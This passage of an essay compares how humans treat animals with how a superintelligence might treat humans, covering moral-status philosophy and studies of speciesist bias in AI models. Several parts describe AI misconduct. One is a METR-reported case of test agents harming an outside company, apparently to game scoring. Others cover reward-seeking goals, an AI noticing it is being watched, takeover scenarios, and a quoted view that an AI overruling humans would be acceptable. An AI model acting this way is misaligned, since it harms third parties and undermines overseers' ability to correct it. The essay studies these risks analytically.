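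Singer's position would require people to give up most meat and many animal experiments. It also gives humans less protection from a superintelligence than it first seems to. Equal consideration means that interests of the same size count equally, so larger interests count for more. Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarians aim to produce as much total happiness as possible, so they seem committed to sacrificing everyone to the monster. Singer, who is a utilitarian, can deny that a superintelligence would be entitled to use humans merely because it was more intelligent, but he would have more trouble denying this if it also felt much more than they do.

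### Nozick's ranks

Nozick also named a view that many people seem to hold, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, people may sacrifice an animal whenever the total benefit to people and other animals exceeds the animal's loss, but nobody may sacrifice a human for the benefit of others. The rule about humans draws on Immanuel Kant, who taught that people must never treat one another merely as means.

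Sencerz warns that Nozick introduced the slogan without necessarily endorsing it, and Nozick calls the view too minimal. He thinks it makes animals too subordinate, because if people always gained more from eating an animal than the animal lost, the view would nearly always let them eat it. He also asks whether it would be all right to breed natural slaves who were content with their lot, and whether domesticating animals was something like that. He thinks Americans gain too little from eating animals to justify doing so.

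Nozick also rejects a defence of farming that Butler had used, that farm animals are better off because they wouldn't exist if people didn't eat them. He imagines a couple who have an extra child only because they plan to eat it when it is three. The child would otherwise never have lived, but once it exists it has claims against its parents, including the one they planned to violate. A superintelligence that bred humans for its own purposes couldn't defend itself by pointing out that they owed it their lives.

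Later in the book, Nozick asks whether beings from another galaxy could stand to us as we think we stand to animals. He distinguishes three kinds of moral status:

- Nobody may sacrifice the being for the sake of any other.
- Others may sacrifice it only for the sake of beings above it.
- Others may sacrifice it for the sake of beings above it or on its own level.

People usually give humans the highest status and animals the lowest, but Nozick suggests that humans may belong in the middle. Their refusal to sacrifice one person for another fits the middle status just as well as the highest, because humans have never met a being above them.

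Nozick then imagines aliens who pass through every stage of moral development that humans do and claim to go through fourteen more, which they can't explain to us. They say that from the last stage they can see it is right to sacrifice humans for their own benefit. A superintelligence might make the same claim, and people couldn't check it. But he observes that later stages aren't always better, since senility also comes only after the earlier stages of life.

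### A threshold that all persons cross

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan defends equal moral status for all persons, even if some use biotechnology to become much more capable than others. He treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can understand reasons, act on them and be accountable to others has full moral status, and being better at these things doesn't give them more. Courts already apply roughly this rule, so a brilliant physicist has the same right not to be murdered as someone who struggled at school.

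On this view, premise 1 is wrong because humans differ from pigs in kind rather than in degree. People may treat pigs differently because pigs fall below the threshold, while humans and a superintelligence would both be above it, however large the gap between them. Humans could ask a superintelligence to justify how it treats them, which pigs can't ask of people.

*Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), from Speaking of Research, a group that supports experiments on animals, uses the same idea to defend them. The Gorgons are imaginary aliens far superior to humans. The paper argues that all moral agents are equal, and that a more rational and moral civilisation would see this and refuse to experiment on humans. This may be a good account of what the Gorgons ought to do, but it is a weak prediction of what they would do, because it assumes that they are moral as well as clever.

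Defenders of the threshold view still have to explain why humans who can't understand reasons are above the threshold, and why the last threshold comes where it does. Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) discuss this problem in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on the moral claims of animals and machines. They call it "suspiciously self-serving" to place humans just above a threshold that puts them ahead of every other animal, and to deny that there could be a higher one.

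Buchanan replies in effect that the line is less arbitrary than it looks, because a being either can or can't take part in giving and answering reasons, and nobody has clearly explained what a higher status would be. Nicholas Agar has objected that we would lack such an explanation even if a higher status existed, just as sheep have no idea what it is to be a person. Both points seem fair. An unknown higher status is possible, but a superintelligence that claimed to have it would owe humans some evidence.

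Even if Buchanan is right, equal status doesn't guarantee equal rights. Parents regard their children as full moral equals but don't let them sign contracts. Buchanan worries that highly enhanced people might build a society so complicated that others couldn't manage their own affairs in it and would lose some rights as a result. Similarly, a superintelligence could accept humans as its equals in status and still decide nearly everything for them.

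### Kagan's graded status

In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees. He thinks a human's interest counts for more than a mouse's even when both have the same amount at stake, because humans have more sophisticated minds. Someone who believes that every being that counts has the same status can still save a human before a mouse, because the human usually has much more to lose, but Kagan doesn't think this is enough.

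We can illustrate this by multiplying each harm or benefit by the status of whoever receives it. Suppose that a pig has a tenth of a human's status and a superintelligence has ten times a human's (both numbers are invented). A 100-unit harm to a pig then counts as 10, so a person must gain more than 10 units to justify it. A 100-unit harm to a human counts as 100, but the superintelligence must also gain more than 10 units to justify it, because each unit it gains counts as 10.

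So if status is graded, premise 1 permits less than people usually assume. Somewhat cheaper bacon probably doesn't justify confining a pig for months, and Kagan regards how people treat animals today as a moral horror. The conclusion about superintelligence is also weaker, since a superintelligence would not be justified in badly harming humans for a trivial gain. Kagan also thinks that animals may have rights that limit such trade-offs, though weaker rights than people have.

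Kagan still accepts the unwelcome conclusion that beings with much more sophisticated minds, if there were any, could count for more than humans do. His view also raises the question whether cleverer humans count for more than others. He suggests that in practice people should use a few broad levels of moral status and ignore differences within each. This keeps humans equal to one another, but a superintelligence might well belong on a higher level.

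### Williams and the alien rulers

Williams thought it was a mistake even to look for a special human ability. If someone tells us there are human beings in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking how intelligent they are. Critics call favoring humans in this way a prejudice like racism, because the only reason for it seems to be "they're one of us".

*The Human Prejudice* replies that humans are more important to us, and that we don't have to claim they are more important absolutely or from the point of view of the universe, because there is no such point of view. A stronger claim is hard to defend. Someone who defends insecticides by saying that human flourishing is better than insect flourishing has to explain why, and Williams finds insects as amazing as anything in evolution. They might answer that humans have culture and language, but humans value those things because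 they have them.

Williams also thinks favoring humans differs from racism and sexism in how people justify it. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they mistreated. "It's a human being" works as a reason without any such claim. He concedes that favoring humans could still be a prejudice.

At the end of the essay, Williams imagines aliens who are smarter and better than we are. As *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) retells the case, they conclude that the universe would be better off if they removed our prejudices, or removed us. Williams suspects that philosophers who rank beings by their abilities would have to collaborate with the aliens. If those philosophers wanted to resist, he can't see how they could be sure they weren't acting on another self-serving prejudice. He thinks others could resist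 out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might defend its culture against a power that wanted to absorb it. He knows such loyalty has often gone with lies and violence, but he thinks humans have no reason to be ashamed of this form of it.

Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist who thinks humans would have duties to much-enhanced successors, objects that someone can care about suffering or rationality without believing that the universe cares about them. Grau replies that such a person's values then have no deeper foundation than Williams's. Lecture notes titled *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* argue that people who say humans are not more important are also speaking from a human point of view, so Williams can't dismiss them by showing that there is no other point of view. That seems right, since Williams shows that loyalty to humans makes sense but doesn't show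 that its critics are confused.

Accepting Williams's view doesn't require anyone to defend factory farms. Grau defends the view and finds the case against factory farming "utterly convincing".

The main drawback of appealing to loyalty is that it would justify humans in resisting a superintelligence but wouldn't give the superintelligence any reason to hold back. If the superintelligence belonged to a group of similar systems, it could be loyal to them instead. Loyalty could also divide humans, since some might come to regard AI systems as friends or family. Schwitzgebel calls it "noxious bigotry" to deny rights to an AI that resembles us psychologically and socially merely because it isn't human.

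### Hume's creatures who cannot resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a species living among humans that is rational but so weak in body and mind that it can't resist them or ever make them feel its resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would require humans to treat these creatures gently, but humans would have no duties of justice to them. The creatures could own nothing, because their only protection would be human compassion and kindness. Hume says this is plainly how humans stand to animals. He adds that Europeans were tempted to imagine that they stood in the same position toward Native Americans, and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity in treating them.

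If a superintelligence became strong enough, humans would be like the weak but rational creatures Hume described. Under his theory, they would have a claim to gentle treatment but not to their land, their savings or a share in decisions.

Hume didn't base morality on a contract, but some contract theories reach the same conclusion. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argues that moral rules are the ones self-interested people would accept because each gains from the others' cooperation. Anyone who has nothing to offer and can't do any harm has no place in the agreement, and Gauthier accepted that animals and some people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside it. On this view, a superintelligence that took everything humans owned might not be acting unjustly. The forecast from Thompson's model depends on a similar condition, that an indifferent AI respects property only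 while someone can punish it or has something it wants. Humans who could neither punish the AI nor offer it anything would lose their practical protection and, if Gauthier is right, their moral claim too.

Many people will reject a contract theory that makes rights depend on strength, because a burglar doesn't gain a right to a house by tying up the owner. Other contract theories avoid this problem. John Rawls asked which rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and McGinn's argument in effect extends this to not knowing one's species. T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule, and humans could reasonably reject one that let a superintelligence use them. These theories would condemn such treatment, which Hume's and Gauthier's might allow, but they would restrain a superintelligence only if it cared about justifying itself to creatures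 it had no need to fear.

### Whether a superintelligence could count for more

Schwitzgebel asks whether an AI could deserve more moral consideration than a human. He imagines one that can feel a trillion times more pleasure than any human, and another whose achievements and friendships are as far beyond our understanding as cryptocurrency is beyond a sea turtle's. Most people would save a baby from a burning house before a dog. Schwitzgebel asks, without answering, whether humans should accept that rescuers would save such an AI before a human, or whether humans would remain its moral equals.

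The question is difficult partly because people have never had to decide what their moral status rests on. Schwitzgebel lists three candidates: the richness of our feelings, our ability to reason, and our capacity for a flourishing life with things like love, art and meaningful work. Humans seem to exceed other animals in all three, so we rank first whichever one matters. An AI might reason far better than we do and feel very little, or feel intense pleasure and hardly reason at all. A superintelligence would by definition reason better than we do, but this wouldn't settle its moral status unless reasoning was what mattered.

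Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom distinguish "super-patients" from "super-beneficiaries" in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). A super-patient would have higher moral status than a human, while a super-beneficiary would need only human status but would get far more well-being from the same resources. For example, a digital mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could have a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. If its life was good, a year of electricity for it might do more good than a year of food for a person, even if each moment of its experience counted no more than one of ours.

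Shulman and Bostrom think a good compromise would let humans keep a small share of resources. If digital minds made the world vastly richer, giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans could be nearly the best outcome by either side's standards. The super-beneficiaries would lose almost nothing, and humans would still be far richer than they are now. Shulman and Bostrom don't show that either side would keep to this compromise.

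Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that humans face pressure from below as well. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If an average insect has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, then together they have as much as

10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹³ humans

which is about 1,200 times the number of people alive. Anyone who adds up feelings may have to put insects first. Someone who says that humans come first because of their more sophisticated minds avoids this, but then has to explain why a more sophisticated AI wouldn't come before humans. The two philosophers disagree about what to do. One is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve their usual priority, and the other would rather change whatever principles imply this.

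Even if a superintelligence had higher moral status than humans, that would not be enough to establish what the argument from intelligence claims. Saving a child before a dog is very different from keeping the dog in a crate for profit. Similarly, a superintelligence could have a stronger claim to be rescued than humans do and still have no right to use humans the way humans use chickens.

### If the superintelligence felt nothing

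Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A superintelligence might lack it, since the definition of superintelligence doesn't require feelings. Schwitzgebel assumes that an AI with no conscious experience would fall far short of being a person, however impressive it was. Such an AI would have no happiness to weigh against ours, and on most of the views above it would not be entitled to use us. Humans would also not wrong it by switching it off.

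Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that a minority of philosophers deny that moral status requires consciousness, and Sinnott-Armstrong has defended this position himself. An AI without feelings might still have goals and plans, and on this view frustrating them could matter morally.

Humans can therefore also argue that a machine that feels nothing isn't entitled to use us, but this doesn't help defend farming on the basis of intelligence. By that defence, sentient aliens more intelligent than us would still be entitled to use us. Anyone who objects that the machine has no feelings also concedes that feelings matter, which is Singer's point about pigs.

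People may not know whether an AI feels anything. Schwitzgebel considers robots that each have a 15% chance of being a person. If a rescuer can save either six of these robots or five humans from a burning building, weighting by probability favours the humans, since six robots count as only 0.9 of a person. With 34 robots the total is 5.1, so the rescuer would let five people die to save machines that may feel nothing. But if the robots are persons, the weighting treats each of them as worth less than a sixth of a human.

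Full rights for a powerful system would include a right not to be switched off, which would remove one of the main ways people could protect themselves from it. Schwitzgebel suggests that developers avoid building AIs whose moral status is unclear, though he doubts that companies and governments would all agree.

### What a sentient superintelligence might believe about humans

Van Belle (2026), of the University of Cape Town, asks in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* how a sentient artificial superintelligence (ASI) would judge us. He proposes eight principles that it might hold and rates his confidence in each as high or low.

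| Principle | What the superintelligence might think or do | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Recurprocity" | Treat weaker beings as it hopes its own successors will treat it | High |
| Increasing morality | Become more compassionate and just as it becomes more conscious | Low |
| Finer moral distinctions | Judge individual humans separately from humanity | High |
| Greater moral variety | Differ from other superintelligences more than humans differ, for better and worse | High |
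| Insurance | Preserve humans in case they have qualities it can't replace | High |
| Precaution | Protect beings that might be sentient | High |
| Family preference | Favour its makers, as children may favour parents | Low |
| Gradualism | Put its own needs above those of less sentient species | High |

Van Belle states that he has no empirical evidence for the principles and calls the ratings subjective. The ratings also don't provide a forecast, because he has high confidence in principles that could lead to opposite outcomes. A superintelligence that followed the precautionary principle would protect humans, while one that put its own needs first might clear them off their land. He calls gradualism "speciesism", but ranking beings by how sentient they are is closer to Kagan's view than to a preference for one's own species.

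He recommends that developers train AIs with rewards instead of punishments where they can, remove needless hatred and violence from training data, and think about what humans could offer a being that reasons better than they do. His best guess is that humans could offer the experience of living in a body, which a machine might be unable to reproduce. The machine would then find humans interesting but might not be kind to them, just as people can be interested in mice without being kind to them.

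"Recurprocity" is the most original of the eight. It resembles the end of McGinn's essay, where he imagines apes ruling the Earth in two million years and wants humans to be able to tell them that we stopped exploiting apes before anyone forced us to. But a superintelligence's kindness to humans would influence its successor only if the successor knew about it and cared. Humans can test the idea now, because some expect to build a successor within a few decades. If the principle were as natural as Van Belle thinks, those people should be especially anxious to treat pigs and chickens well. Some of them are, but this has had little noticeable effect on meat sales.

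## What the animal cases share and how AI differs from a species

Judging how a superintelligence should treat humans requires moral argument, but people who forecast how it would treat them rely heavily on how humans have treated particular animals. This table compares nine of the main cases.

| Animals | What people wanted | Whether they intended the harm | Whether the animals were useful | What limited the harm |
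|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | Land, minerals and meat | Poachers did, most others didn't | Slightly, for meat and tourism | Guards and vets, for some groups |
| Moas | Meat and eggs | Each death, but not the extinction | Yes, as food | Nothing |
| Haast's eagles | The moas that the eagles ate | No | No | Nothing |
| West African black rhinos | Horn | Each death | Yes, once dead | A trade ban that failed |
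| Antarctic blue whales | Oil | Each death, but not the near-extinction | Yes, until substitutes replaced the oil | Scarcity, substitutes and legal protection |
| Broiler chickens | Cheap meat | The slaughter, but not the lameness | Yes | A few laws, and customers who pay more |
| Working horses | Pulling power | The slaughter of some | Yes, until tractors improved | People who kept horses for pleasure |
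| Bulldogs | A flat-faced companion | No | Yes, as company | Owners' affection and vets |
| Rats and mosquitoes | To be rid of them | Yes | No | Fast breeding and hiding |

Mammoths belong with the moas if hunters were the main cause of their extinction.

People set out to get rid of the animals only in the cases of rats and mosquitoes. In the other cases, people wanted something else, and the way they got it harmed the animals. Usefulness protected chickens as a species, but not rhinos. The limits on harm came from the animals' biology, from markets or from other people, and none came from the animals asking for better treatment.

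The table isn't a fair sample, because people who write about AI often choose an animal to illustrate a point they already hold. The powerful agent is also human in every case, so the table provides something closer to one observation than to nine of how powerful agents behave in general, and adding more animals wouldn't help. How much we can learn about AI from these cases depends on how closely AI systems will resemble humans, and there are several reasons to expect large differences.

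### People build AI systems

Gorillas had no control over how humans developed, but people choose what an AI system learns from and what behaviour to reward, and can test the system before releasing it.

The closest animal precedent is the dog. People bred dogs from wolves over thousands of years, partly for tameness, and most dogs are gentle with their owners. So one species can shape the character of another. But breeders could see which dogs bit people, and a group of people could still overpower a dog that turned out badly. If developers misjudge a system more capable than they are, they may not be able to correct the mistake.

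Developers could easily misjudge an AI's goals, because they cannot write goals directly into a language model and training shapes them imperfectly. Suppose one model's goal is to help its users and another's is to get high scores in training. As long as helpful answers score highest, the two behave alike and training favours neither. They behave differently only when there is a way to score well without helping, which may first happen after release.

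*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes an incident of this sort. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI agents harmed an outside company, apparently to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI didn't want this to happen, and the agents don't seem to have had anything against the company. In that respect they resembled the people in most rows of the table. But the nature of the test made hacking more likely than it would be in ordinary office work, and investigators had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote. The incident is good evidence that developers don't fully control what their systems pursue, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

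### Conitzer's humans who serve ants

Suppose that training worked perfectly and a superintelligence did exactly what its makers asked. The computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that this could still go badly, because the makers might not understand enough to ask for the right things. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans are unable to imagine, so he imagines that ants had somehow managed to design humans to serve them. He describes several ways this could turn out:

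- Humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but never study anything else. When a disease strikes, they have no idea what to do, and the ants die.
- Humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They set up huge anteater farms and release the animals beside the ants so that they can kill them. The ants couldn't have foreseen this and can't understand it afterwards.
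- Humans may study the world but can only give the ants information. They can tell ants where food is, but they can't explain an infection.
- Humans may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but aren't allowed to develop an antifungal drug.
- Humans may do anything that leaves the anthill unchanged. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting ants, while the ants stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is.
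- Humans try to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A council decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly.

In the last version, Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would be a very different creature. If the council simply maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for ants.

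Conitzer concedes that his analogy is "very much broken" in one respect, since humans and ants both evolved, while we create AI. He thinks this doesn't matter for his purpose, because he is asking what success would look like, not how to achieve it. The thought experiment is a useful answer to people who think that building AI removes the danger, because the ants in his stories get to design the humans.

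The argument depends on a gap as wide as the one between ants and humans. A doctor can explain infection to almost any adult but not to an ant. If people could understand nearly anything with enough help, a superintelligence could describe its options and let them choose. Conitzer sees no good reason to be confident that people could understand that much. He points out that physicists still lack an intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But engineers have used quantum physics to design lasers and computer chips for decades, so people can make sensible decisions about things they don't grasp intuitively.

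He also suspects that many researchers who work on aligning "superintelligence" have a more modest system in mind, such as one that is much faster than people or much better at engineering but worse at other things. Such a system could still be very dangerous. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, adapted from *Human Compatible*, Russell notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but this has not freed them from human control.

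Conitzer acknowledges that some of his outcomes aren't that bad. The ants whose anthill is sacred miss many opportunities, but they are safer than any animal in the table.

### Whether the wish to dominate comes from evolution

Another objection is that humans dominate other animals because evolution gave them a taste for it. Russell quotes the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who says that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has said that AI systems won't have jealousy or an instinct for self-preservation unless people build them in.

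It is plausible that humans evolved a drive to compete, since ancestors who didn't compete for food, mates and rank left fewer descendants. AI systems have no such ancestry, although language models learn from the writing of people who do.

Russell replies that a machine doesn't need these drives as instincts, because it would acquire them as instrumental goals. He says this is true of "any objective we do build in", which seems too strong. A system translating a letter finishes in seconds and gains nothing from seizing a power station. His argument is much stronger for goals that are very large or never finished, and even then it holds only when gaining resources is worth the trouble and risk. It therefore depends mostly on Ngo's second premise, that AIs will have large-scale goals.

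The table suggests a simpler answer to Pinker: the harm didn't require an alpha-male psychology or a wish to dominate. Whalers wanted to sell oil, and Cecile Steele wanted to make money from her chicks. Their customers' demand kept growing, and the harm grew with it. For an AI to cause harm in the same way, it would have to want something similarly hard to satisfy, and whether it would is an open question.

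Russell also discusses a different doubt from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal humans gave it would also understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replies that it might understand them and still not regard them as problems. This seems right. The poultry companies that let vets score their birds could have learned how many were lame, and understanding lameness didn't by itself make anyone breed slower-growing chickens.

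Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce.

### Many AI systems under shared laws

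Chickens may fare badly because they are outside the law's protection rather than because they are weak. Retired people and small countries are also much weaker than others who could rob them, yet they mostly keep what they have. Animals don't share a legal system with humans and can't sign contracts, sue or testify. AI systems, however, already work inside human institutions, and there may be a great many of them, with none strong enough to ignore the rest.

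This is a serious objection, but it leaves out why the strong accept the law. Working people support pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old. Large countries benefit from fairly stable borders. AI systems might have no comparable stake in the rules that protect humans.

Animals live under human law, which mostly treats them as property. A legal system does little to protect those whose interests the lawmakers ignore. If AI systems came to draft most laws, argue most cases and do most of the policing, the rules could gradually change to humans' disadvantage without anyone breaking them.

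Having many systems could make people safer or less safe. Suppose that each of 100 systems has a 1% chance of being dangerously misaligned (an invented figure) and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one is misaligned is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

while the chance that most of them are is practically zero. If the other systems can restrain one bad one, large numbers protect people. If one is enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by releasing a virus, large numbers make things worse.

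The assumption that the systems are independent is also doubtful. If all 100 are copies of the same model, there is a 1% chance that they are all misaligned, with no others to restrain them. Real systems would probably be neither fully independent nor identical, because a few companies train most of the leading models by similar methods.

Pinker argues that the culture of safety in advanced societies will deal with the serious risks from AI. Russell answers that advanced societies also produced Chernobyl and global warming, and that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, which Pinker discourages. Nuclear power gives each of them some support. Engineers learned a lot from its accidents and made later reactors safer, but only because the accidents left people alive to learn from them.

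### What language models learn about animals

Evolution shaped human attitudes to animals over a very long time, whereas a language model gets its attitudes from human writing, which includes both *Animal Liberation* and recipes for roast pork. If a superintelligence grew out of such models, it might inherit our compassion for weaker creatures, or our habit of making exceptions for the ones we like to eat. Researchers have tested which of these attitudes current models have learned.

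In *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022), Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues reported some of the earliest tests of how AI models describe and judge the treatment of different animals. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, what various animals were good for. It answered "companionship, hunting, herding, protection" for dogs and "pork, bacon, ham, sausages" for pigs. They also questioned Delphi, a system trained on people's moral judgments. Delphi called killing a pig on the street cruel, but answered that it was okay to kill a pig that had lived a miserable life in a factory farm.

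The same researchers found a bias in image-recognition programs. They collected 100 pictures each of free-range hens, factory-farmed hens, free-range pigs and factory-farmed pigs. Most of the five programs they tested were much worse at recognising the factory-farmed animals, probably because the photographs used in training mostly show farm animals outdoors, as people like to imagine them.

In *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI*, Ghose, Tse and colleagues (2024) tried to put numbers on a model's concern for animals. They combined 24 questions, 17 animals and 8 points of view, which gave

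24 × 17 × 8 = 3,264

answers from each of two models, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.1. ChatGPT 4 then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how far it considered the animal's own perspective. In the averages they published, answers written from the viewpoint of public opinion scored 92 for dogs, 57 for chickens, 54 for cows, 45 for pigs and 23 for shrimp. Ghose and colleagues present this as a trial of their method and don't draw conclusions from it. One of the tested models also did the marking, so the exact scores don't mean much, but the order is about what one would expect from human culture.

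In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) ran larger tests. They used an AI model to help write 1,003 statements, such as one praising a new pigskin jacket, and asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur more often (49%) than for meat (28%), which matches Western norms. More capable models were not consistently more critical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 30% of the statements wrong, and its successors, 3.7 and 4, judged 19% and 21% wrong.

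Whether 34% is too low depends on one's ethical views, since many people think there is nothing wrong with leather. But the result counts against the hope that greater intelligence alone will bring greater concern for animals.

Jotautaitė and colleagues then compared seven models with people. In one set of dilemmas, two boats are sinking, one carrying humans and the other dogs or pigs, and there is time to save only one boat. The models nearly always saved a single human over as many as 100 animals. American adults favoured humans much less strongly, and children aged five to nine even less so.

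In another set of scenarios, only one of two dying patients can receive a medicine. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities, all seven models had no preference. When the chimpanzee had greater abilities than the human, five of the seven preferred to save the chimpanzee, and the other two had no preference. The 296 people in the comparison group favoured the human throughout.

A possible explanation for both results is that the models give more weight to mental ability than to species, and save the humans in the boats because humans usually have more mental ability. The argument from intelligence relies on the same principle. A superintelligence that applied it would rank itself above humans, which would be bad for them. But Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that the models may have relied on mental ability only because the question drew attention to it. None of the dilemmas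 involved an AI, and developers have since replaced most of these models.

### From what models say to what they do

Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* cautions that nearly any AI will say it cares about animals, because that is the expected answer, but that its advice to users may not reflect that concern. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested what models do when they can spend a customer's money.

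They set up ten models as travel agents that could search for activities and buy tickets. A customer asked for something to do in a particular city without mentioning animals. In Seville, for example, the customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle. The model had seven options, including a bullfight, a visit to a farm that breeds fighting bulls and a flamenco show. There were 13 such scenarios, each in four versions that changed the prices, the ratings or the order of the options. Each model did everything three times, for a total of

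13 × 4 × 3 = 156

trials. A model that picked options at random would have avoided the harmful ones 65% of the time.

Of the ten models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 avoided harmful options most often, in 64.7% of trials. The other nine did so in 19% to 40%. The researchers had deliberately made the harmful option the best fit for the customer's request, so a human travel agent trying to please the customer might also have booked a bullfight. The low scores show that the models put the request before the animals, but they don't show whether the models are worse than people in this respect, because nobody has yet tested human agents on the same scenarios.

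In a second version, the models worked for a travel company whose brand favoured trips good for people, animals and places. The instructions didn't mention bullfights or tell the models what to book. Every model improved, by between 17 and 77 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%. So the models could apparently recognise which activities harmed animals, but mostly didn't act on this knowledge unless their employer's values gave them a reason to. Part of the improvement may reflect how well newer models follow instructions.

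The results also varied widely between activities. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Brazilek and colleagues compared these rates with the share of public discussion of each activity that was about animal welfare, which they estimated from web searches, news articles and Wikipedia. The two were moderately correlated (0.58, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but this is tentative because there were only 13 scenarios.

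If models learn concern from public criticism, their treatment of animals may be a poor guide to how they would treat humans. People have written far more about cruelty to people than about cruelty to camels, so a model trained on this writing could overlook the welfare of camels used for rides and still give great weight to human rights.

Developers can also try to teach compassion directly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on 3,000 specially written documents about compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on example conversations instead. But the advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples unrelated to animals. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) also reports that compassion added in this way weakens during later training, by amounts that depend on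 the subject.

Both papers are relevant to Hinton's hope of giving AI something like maternal instincts. Concern for weaker beings seems fairly easy to add to current models and to lose. But the experiments are small compared with commercial training, and a company that wanted the concern to last could keep reinforcing it.

### Judging an AI by how it treats weaker agents

People could gauge how a superintelligence would treat them by watching how it treats something weaker than itself. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes a "Shepherd Test" based on this idea. In its example, a household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and an electronic pet that needs recharging. The household robot gets rewards only for keeping the house clean, safe and efficient. Observers would see whether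 it helps the others, controls them or lets them run out of power, and how it justifies its actions.

Bouneffouf and colleagues suggest scoring the AI from 0 to 1 on four things: how much it uses the weaker agents for its own goals, how much it controls them, how much it cares for them without benefiting, and how highly it values its own survival. To pass, it must score well above 0.5 on use, control and survival, and in a middle range on care.

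This is an odd standard for safety. An AI that was kind to the other robots and never exploited them would fail, because the test measures whether an AI behaves as humans do towards animals. Bouneffouf and colleagues call this a potentially dangerous threshold, which suggests that a pass should cause alarm. But they also say that an AI that passed would recognise the ethical risks of domesticating humans and so avoid it. That doesn't follow from how the test is scored, and they haven't run it on any system.

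A version that rewarded care and penalised exploitation would make more sense, but the results could still mislead. People who treat their dogs tenderly often eat factory-farmed chicken, so someone who had watched humans only with dogs would have predicted very poorly how they treat chickens. A capable AI might also realise it was being watched.

### An AI that shares our present values

Most work on alignment aims to make AI do what humans want. Brian Kateman, who campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, argues in the Los Angeles Times article *The real AI nightmare* that this could be a disaster for animals. People want cheap meat and eggs, so an AI that served them perfectly might run factory farms more efficiently and on a larger scale, with fewer workers to object to what they saw. He reports that large producers, including Tyson Foods in the United States and Mowi, a Norwegian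 fish farming company, have begun experimenting with AI to improve efficiency.

People who fear a superintelligence that ignores their interests might build one that helps them keep ignoring the interests of chickens. This worry connects the two readings of the analogy.

An obedient AI wouldn't necessarily make things worse for farmed animals, though. Most people want meat without the suffering. If AI helped scientists grow meat from cells at a lower price, people might raise far fewer chickens, just as they kept far fewer working horses once machines replaced them. But breeders have so far used nearly every improvement in poultry science to produce more chicken, and an AI might continue this.

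Kateman proposes "sentient alignment", meaning that AI should act in the interests of every being that can feel pleasure or pain, including AI systems if any turn out to be sentient. He admits that this could go against what most humans want, for example if an AI closed zoos, banned animal testing or destroyed some ecosystems to reduce wild animals' suffering. He quotes Singer as saying that it would still be a good outcome if a benevolent superintelligence sometimes put the interests of animals or AIs before ours, even if we didn't control it.

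Letting an AI overrule humans for the sake of chickens would require a great deal of trust, because it could also overrule them when it has misjudged what chickens need or when its idea of benevolence has gone wrong in training. People who share Singer's ethics might therefore still prefer an AI that humans can correct, while they themselves try to change what humans want. The history of cage bans suggests that chickens could wait a long time to benefit from this approach.

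### Whether to argue by analogy at all

Some critics object to reasoning by analogy. Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, writes that people often use analogies as arguments when they only illustrate a position. A vivid comparison can suggest that someone has a specific, credible model of how AI will behave when nobody does.

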